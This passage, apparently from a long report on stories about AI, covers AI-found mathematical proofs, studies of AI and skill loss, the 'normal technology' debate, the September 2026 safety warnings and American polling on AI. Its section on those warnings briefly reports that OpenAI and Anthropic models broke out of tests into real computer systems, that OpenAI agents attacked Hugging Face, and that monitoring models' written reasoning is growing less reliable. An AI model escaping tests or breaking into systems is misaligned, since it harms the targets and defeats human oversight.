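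Famous problems were a good proxy for mathematical understanding while people had to solve them, because years of failed attempts usually produced new ideas that were useful elsewhere. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer did much to create modern number theory while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, which he never fully proved. An AI system can produce a proof without anyone learning from it. Alpöge's first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could read. A version from five days later had 76,000 lines, which a team could study with effort. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

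The answers themselves are also useful. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof made them unconditional. At least one of the AI proofs also contains a new idea. Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. The medallists' complaint is therefore stronger against how the companies choose problems than against using AI to solve problems at all. People can learn from a proof they didn't find, as students do, but they have to want to, and fewer people may train for ten years to explain what a machine has done.

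### Do people become more capable?

The best evidence on whether AI improves people's own abilities comes from experiments that take the AI away afterwards. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice. In the exam they did about as well as the unaided group, so the hints prevented the harm but left students no better at mathematics than practising without AI.

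Adults learning something new can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no commercial interest in this result.

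Experienced people may also lose skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The doctors weren't assigned to AI at random, so a change in their patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

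Other studies find lasting gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. With its help, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than before they got it. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that students in a Harvard physics course learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material.

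The difference seems to depend mainly on whether people still do the thinking. The support agents read each suggestion and decided whether to use it, dozens of times a day, while the Turkish students could simply copy answers. This fits Engelbart's view that training is part of the system. But companies need their chatbots to please users, and someone with homework due tomorrow usually wants the answer.

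Losing a skill matters when people still have to judge what the machine produces, as they do in Licklider's division of labour. A doctor who can no longer find a growth will struggle to notice when the AI has missed one. The loss doesn't matter for tasks people hand over completely, if the machine is always available, just as few people miss being able to shoe a horse.

### AI as normal technology

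People who expect AI to bring large benefits slowly interpret this evidence differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is normal as fundamental to the dispute.

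*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

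Narayanan also points to radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outdo them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing. Narayanan doubts the reason is that radiologists outperform AI at some identifiable task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

People were using AI less than the headlines implied. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI when Narayanan gave the talk, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy rises by 0.125% to 0.875%, the range he gives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they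 answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They also warn that some gains cancel out. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, the lawyers do more work without making the outcome more just.

Amodei accepts nearly all of these obstacles but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens to them as AI improves. He expects them to hold AI back at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around them, for instance by designing experiments that replace slow animal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are, and should be, outside AI systems, so better AI can't remove them. They note that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone knows its drawbacks. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar complaint about Andreessen, who calls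 AI "our Philosopher's Stone". They mock the idea of a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress.

The software figures from 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, and so does the wider economy, where most firms don't yet use AI and the measured effects on employment are small. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years, that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025, and so far it does for most people.

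Mathematics fits their timetable less well. Narayanan argues in his slides that most tasks aren't like chess, in which computers can out-calculate people, and few people in early 2025 would have grouped research mathematics with chess. Mathematicians also changed their habits in far less than a decade. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Mathematicians need no new machinery or legislation to use AI, so it can spread quickly where such outside limits are weak. That is consistent with the theory of speed limits, but not with a general timetable of decades.

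Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how slowly abilities spread, however fast they improve. That is fair, but it means only evidence about the use of AI and its effects can test their view. They make one important exception, conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People still choose the tasks and do the harder ones, so this is not yet self-improvement, but the claim that researchers are nowhere close has become harder to defend.

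So far the evidence supports Amodei on what AI can do and Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly most people benefit. Drug development combines hard science with slow experiments and strict regulation, so it should eventually show whether AI can overcome the limits on progress or only reach them sooner. If the systems of late 2026 count as Amodei's powerful AI, the benefits he promises are due between 2031 and 2036. Well before then, patients should be entering trials of many more drugs that work well enough to be tested in short trials.

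## Who spreads these stories, and do they gain by it?

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei looked forward to cures for most diseases. In another, published in September 2026, he called on AI companies to slow down. His own company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and a frightening story might make those shares look as valuable as a hopeful one would. Investors, chip makers, journalists and critics of AI also stand to gain from the stories they tell.

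### Whose views reach the news

In 2017 Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a study of the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. They searched about three million articles for passages about AI and paid online workers to rate each passage as optimistic or pessimistic and to note the hopes and fears in it. Coverage grew sharply after 2009, and optimism outweighed pessimism throughout. But worries about losing control of AI became more common in the later years, as did hopes for healthcare. The study covers only one American newspaper and ends six years before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

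For a 2018 report, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets had published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. When journalists base their coverage on a company's announcements, the company has already done some of the selecting that Entman calls framing, even if they quote it to criticise it.

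Anthis and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets that verified accounts posted up to April 2023. Their software placed words that people use in similar ways close together in a mathematical space, then picked out clusters. One cluster from the tweets included "displace", "wages" and "being replaced", and the researchers labelled it "Job Replacement". They then discussed the clusters with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023.

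Newspapers gave relatively more attention to the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and Twitter gave relatively more to social issues, such as European law. This method identifies only topics, so it can't show whether industry still supplies as large a share of the sources as it did in 2018.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within a week in September, four people at the two companies issued public warnings.

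The first was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September that AI is "grown more than designed", so even its developers can't fully explain what it does. OpenAI's main safeguard is to read the notes a model writes while it reasons, which he reported is becoming less reliable. He also expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI over the next few years. He concluded that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

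On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human staff worked. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) centred on this contrast. The headline of a Chinese article, Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了！* (2026), said that all humanity must brake. Pachocki had written that large training runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the researchers. The article put a different sentence in quotation marks, saying that the experiments are unfathomable and that the results often stun the researchers.

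Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

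Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in its headline but weakened the claim by giving the chance that AI "could" kill everyone, rather than that it will. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" but told readers that Hubinger considers the current risk low. The worst version, Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), appeared on a small news site. It attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and made the deadline about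 six years earlier, apparently by confusing "the end of the decade" with "the next decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4%, less than half the headline's figure.

Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would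 then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Paddo's summary, that Amodei had agreed with the whistleblower and then "published a plan to keep building", is unkind but accurate, since Amodei says explicitly that he doesn't want training to stop.

Coxon's posts had 142 million views within two days and 169 million by 13 September, which Paddo calculates is 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds this odd, because Coxon was a junior employee repeating a warning that people had heard for years. But Coxon's readers, unlike Leike's, had just learned that AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. Coxon's message was also more striking because a senior colleague who still works at the company confirmed it the next day.

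### Is fear a sales pitch?

Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt, so he evidently expected people to say it was. The communication scholar Michael Serazio makes the best case for this suspicion in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that AI companies need huge sums from investors, who will only pay for an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end the human race. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can also handle work emails. He grants that the danger may be real and the speakers sincere, but says a warning can work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it to.

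His own research suggests that companies don't rely on fear to win customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. When companies pay to address the public, they tell the human-growth story. Serazio's argument applies better to investors, who don't need to like AI to buy a share of whatever it becomes.

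There is also some evidence that warnings about advanced AI can draw people into building it, against the speaker's wishes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites entrepreneurs. They cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades trying to prevent dangerous AI, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They also note that anyone can dismiss a claim about AI as a "marketing ploy" without examining it, and that this framing became more persuasive after the collapse of Theranos, a company that lied about its blood tests.

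A second charge is that companies warn of danger to get rules that suit them. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf says is winning the race, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, makes a similar complaint on behalf of China. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards would turn the present ranking into law.

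This charge is usually about the cost of complying. If a team of evaluators cost $30 million a year, that would be a very small expense for Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter, but a firm with sales of $100 million would spend 30% of its revenue on it. But Amodei's proposal applies to companies at the frontier, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford the evaluators.

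A limit on the pace of development is more suspect, because it could preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei recommends it partly on these grounds, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a limit could also hurt Anthropic, which needs rapid growth to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Altman and Musk, whose companies are trying to overtake Anthropic, also responded favourably to the plan, which would be strange if it helped only Amodei. It might still help all three against newcomers, and a favourable response commits Altman and Musk to little until a law follows.

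Karpf's sharpest objection is that the evaluators will not be independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that will sooner or later apply to the company they are supposed to check, while matching the salary would make them depend on funders with a stake in the industry. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei cites bank supervisors as his model, but their power comes from the government that sends them.

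The September essay already asks governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators, so Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Who would pay the evaluators is still a good question.

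### What a warning costs

AI companies' reaction in September is evidence against the idea that warnings are good advertising. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, report that the companies were in "full panic". They already knew that the public disliked AI and hated data centres, and they feared that both American parties would rush to slow or stop them before the November elections. Several members of Congress called for regulation within two days of Coxon's resignation.

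A warning that hurts the AI industry could still help one company in it. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful AI company. If, to use invented figures, warnings shrank the market for AI by 5% but raised Anthropic's share of it from 40% to 45%, its sales would still grow by about 7%. The industry's panic therefore doesn't rule out that a company could gain from spreading warnings. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is harder to explain this way, because it damages the reputation that would bring in customers.

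The advertising theory explains even less about people who give up money to speak. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he would have received them two months later. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. In September he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". But people who leave one company may stay in the industry. Leike, for example, criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety when he resigned, and then joined Anthropic.

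Other people who gave the warning had no AI company to promote. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good wrote his note about extinction in 1998. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking was giving similar warnings. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for more than a decade that machines with badly chosen goals could be disastrous. Amodei says in his November essay that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, and a paper he co-wrote that year on accidents in AI systems confirms this.

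Ball himself names Bostrom and Hawking, so it is hard to accept his subtitle's claim that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. He is more convincing when he says the industry now sets the terms of debate. Interviewers treat people who build AI as authorities on the future of humanity, although training a model and predicting its effect on the world are different skills. The early warnings show that people with no product to sell can also conclude that AI could cause human extinction, but they don't explain why newspapers now give the idea so much space.

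### Optimists and critics

Predicting benefits usually costs people who sell AI less money than warning of dangers, so optimism deserves at least as much suspicion as fear. Nobody at an AI company has to give up shares to predict a cure for cancer. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and a regulator who followed his manifesto would leave those companies alone. Altman promises abundant intelligence, which is also what OpenAI sells.

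Chip makers have a particularly clear interest, because they earn money on every data centre, even those that never make a profit. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accused Amodei of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Karpf makes the same charge, but Huang had a motive Karpf lacks, since a slowdown could cut Nvidia's sales. Five months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it now gains from Anthropic's success too.

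Critics of AI gain an audience. Karpf writes that he regularly dissects the manifestos of technology executives, and a new one gives him something to publish. Serazio mentions his latest book in the article about sales pitches. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sold many copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes on the industry's false expertise, co-wrote *The AI Con* the same year. These rewards are tiny compared with the trillion-dollar valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic hope for, but they may matter just as much to the people who receive them. Professional sceptics would lose readers if they started to believe the companies, and so would professional pessimists if they became less worried.

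The Huxiu commentary argues that people who spread fear gain influence while others suffer the consequences. It also advises China to press ahead while public opinion holds America back, so its author has a national motive for persuading Chinese readers that talk of danger is a Western storytelling habit. News outlets profit from both sides. Fortune published Coxon's warning in September and Serazio's attack on such warnings a month later.

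### How much should a motive count?

A motive matters because it affects what a speaker would say if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger. A disinterested expert would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

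Now suppose the speaker profits from fear and would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The reader learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 20%. The speaker's motive makes the warning uninformative, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

By the same reasoning, statements that a speaker would rather not make deserve extra weight. Hubinger's claim that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is one of these, since he is in an excellent position to know and saying so can only embarrass his employer. His figure of 10%, which most headlines were about, deserves less weight because it is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and nobody can check it.

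VandeHei and Allen point out that AI companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, so the people with the most to gain are often the best informed. Agreement among these insiders is still weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

Some claims don't require trust. Anthropic gained much publicity from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its motive doesn't matter because a computer can check the proof. No such check exists for a prediction of extinction or a promise to double the human lifespan. Outsiders can, however, check many of the smaller claims behind the September warnings, such as whether models are getting better at escaping from tests and whether their written reasoning still reveals what they are doing. They need access to the companies' systems and an income that doesn't depend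 on what they find.

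## What does the public believe, and do stories change it?

In a September 2026 poll of roughly 2,000 American adults for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Only 26% thought that AI leaders warned of extinction as a marketing stunt. Americans had a low opinion of AI well before that month's warnings, though how low it looks depends partly on the question asked.

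### Five surveys and their wording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for Our World in Data. He included only surveys with random samples. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center used online panels whose members the pollsters had recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out panels that anyone can join because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

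All five surveys found more negative views than positive. In Pew's, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac's March survey offered no middle answer, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

Pew's middle answer makes enthusiasm look rarer than it is. Many people with mixed feelings seem to give a positive answer when they have to choose, though the comparison is rough because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences. Even if everyone in Pew's middle group had chosen "more excited", the total would have been 46%, less than the 52% who were mainly concerned.

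Pew also changed its question. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It now asks only about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The old wording may have kept concern down, because a program that recognises pictures sounds fairly harmless. Pew treats the results as a single trend, in which mainly concerned people outnumbered mainly excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and nearly six to one in 2026, but some of that increase could come from the change in wording.

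Differences between age groups are safer to interpret, because people of all ages answered the same question in any one year. This table, from figures in McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
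| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023 because changes in different age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026), which asks different questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.

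The latest polls show more negative views of AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Pew survey of 5,273 adults the same month also found that more people worried about the pace than before (Park 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools rose sharply, and young adults drove the increase. Harm to the environment and harm to schools are not part of any of the three main stories about AI.

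### Extinction, jobs and benefits

The most quoted figure on extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is fair if the risk can be small. The words "could" and "potentially" cover even unlikely outcomes, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think will never happen.

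Fewer people agree when the question is about what will happen. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, 41% were. These questions went to different samples and YouGov's didn't single out AI, so wording can't account for the whole gap. Still, an article that cites only the 73% figure can make the public seem more frightened than one that cites only the 27%.

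Most of the 73% also don't seem to fear a successor species. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Only the second worry fits the evolutionary story. Many Americans apparently accept that story's ending, human extinction, but think humans using AI would cause it.

The economic-burden story has the widest support, at least the part about jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs. The small effects on employment so far don't show that the majority is wrong, because the question covers two decades. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. But by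 May 2026, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes, according to YouGov (2026). None of these questions covers the other economic fear, that the companies building AI will fail to repay their debts.

Americans believe parts of the human-growth story, especially about science and medicine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. But in a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81% wanted both a human and an AI tool to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate than a human. Another 14% would rely on a human alone, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

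### A world without work

Americans rejected the human-growth story most sharply in a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that polls for Democrats. According to Teslo, the firm asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% opposed it and 15% were unsure. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button that would stop AI from advancing.

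The survey also gives some idea of how the public would respond to AI successionists. Of those surveyed, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The other 41% includes people who were unsure, and people who accept rule by AI do not necessarily want humanity replaced.

Teslo describes the sample as representative of American adults, but it is probably not a probability sample. Blue Rose drew on "online web panels" for its March report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026). For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), it weighted an online survey to match registered voters. Weighting can correct for having too few old people or too many Democrats, but not fully for differences between people who join survey panels and people of the same age and party who don't. Such a bias would have to be enormous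 to reverse 65% against 20%. The 58% is less secure because it is only eight points above half.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "a world without work" may suggest either an extension of Keynes's fifteen-hour week or being unable to pay the rent. Blue Rose separately asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from the answers that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65% may therefore have rejected a world without work because they feared poverty, not because they objected to leisure.

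The 58% who would push Blue Rose's button to stop AI probably include many people who would have chosen to slow it down if the poll had offered that option. In September Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% of Americans wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. If all of the 30% would push the button, about six in ten of the 47% would also have to push it to reach 58%. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

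ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks Blue Rose's March report for emphasizing the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and playing down the finding that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, calls the second result "actual public sentiment". The complaint about emphasis is reasonable, but ITIF has itself chosen an unusually optimistic result. YouGov found in May that 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% were optimistic.

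### Parties and countries

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points after 2023. Roser reports that by June 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

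Voters in both parties were hearing about the same AI systems, so the systems alone can't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. A likely reason is that people follow their own party's politicians, and since January 2025 a Republican president has mostly promoted AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) fits this explanation, because it concerns confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, which tends to depend on who governs. But most of the rise among Democrats came before 2024, under a president of their own party, so this is at best a partial explanation.

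Democrats and Republicans differ more about how serious AI's risks are than about whether they exist. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Among Harris voters, 58% favoured pausing development, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

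The fear of job losses is common far beyond America. In a 2026 Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People also expect it to worsen inequality. General concern about AI varies much more between countries and is especially widespread in rich ones. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country and only 16% in South Korea, so American opinion isn't typical of the world's. South Korea is rich too, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. People in poorer countries may be less concerned because they have fewer office jobs for AI to take and more to gain from cheap medical advice or tutoring.

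### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long suspected that stories about extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published before ChatGPT, voiced this worry. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, disagreed with them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

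The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer questions, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. Participants were not drawn at random from the public, so their average level of worry may differ from the public's. But the researchers randomly assigned what each participant read, so differences between the groups should reflect the reading.

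One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

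The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group. A dash means the study didn't use that measure.

| Belief | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
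| Present harms are likely (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter a lot (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they applied a stricter standard. Only three effects in the table met it: the two increases in worry about existential risk on the five-point scale and the February increase in worry about present harms. The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction, by about 7% of the scale in February, and if anything made them more worried about present harms too. In all groups, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

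Only one result supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 in May that narrowly missed the stricter standard. In June, with a larger sample, the researchers found a small rise instead. The June estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. A distraction effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the critics suggest.

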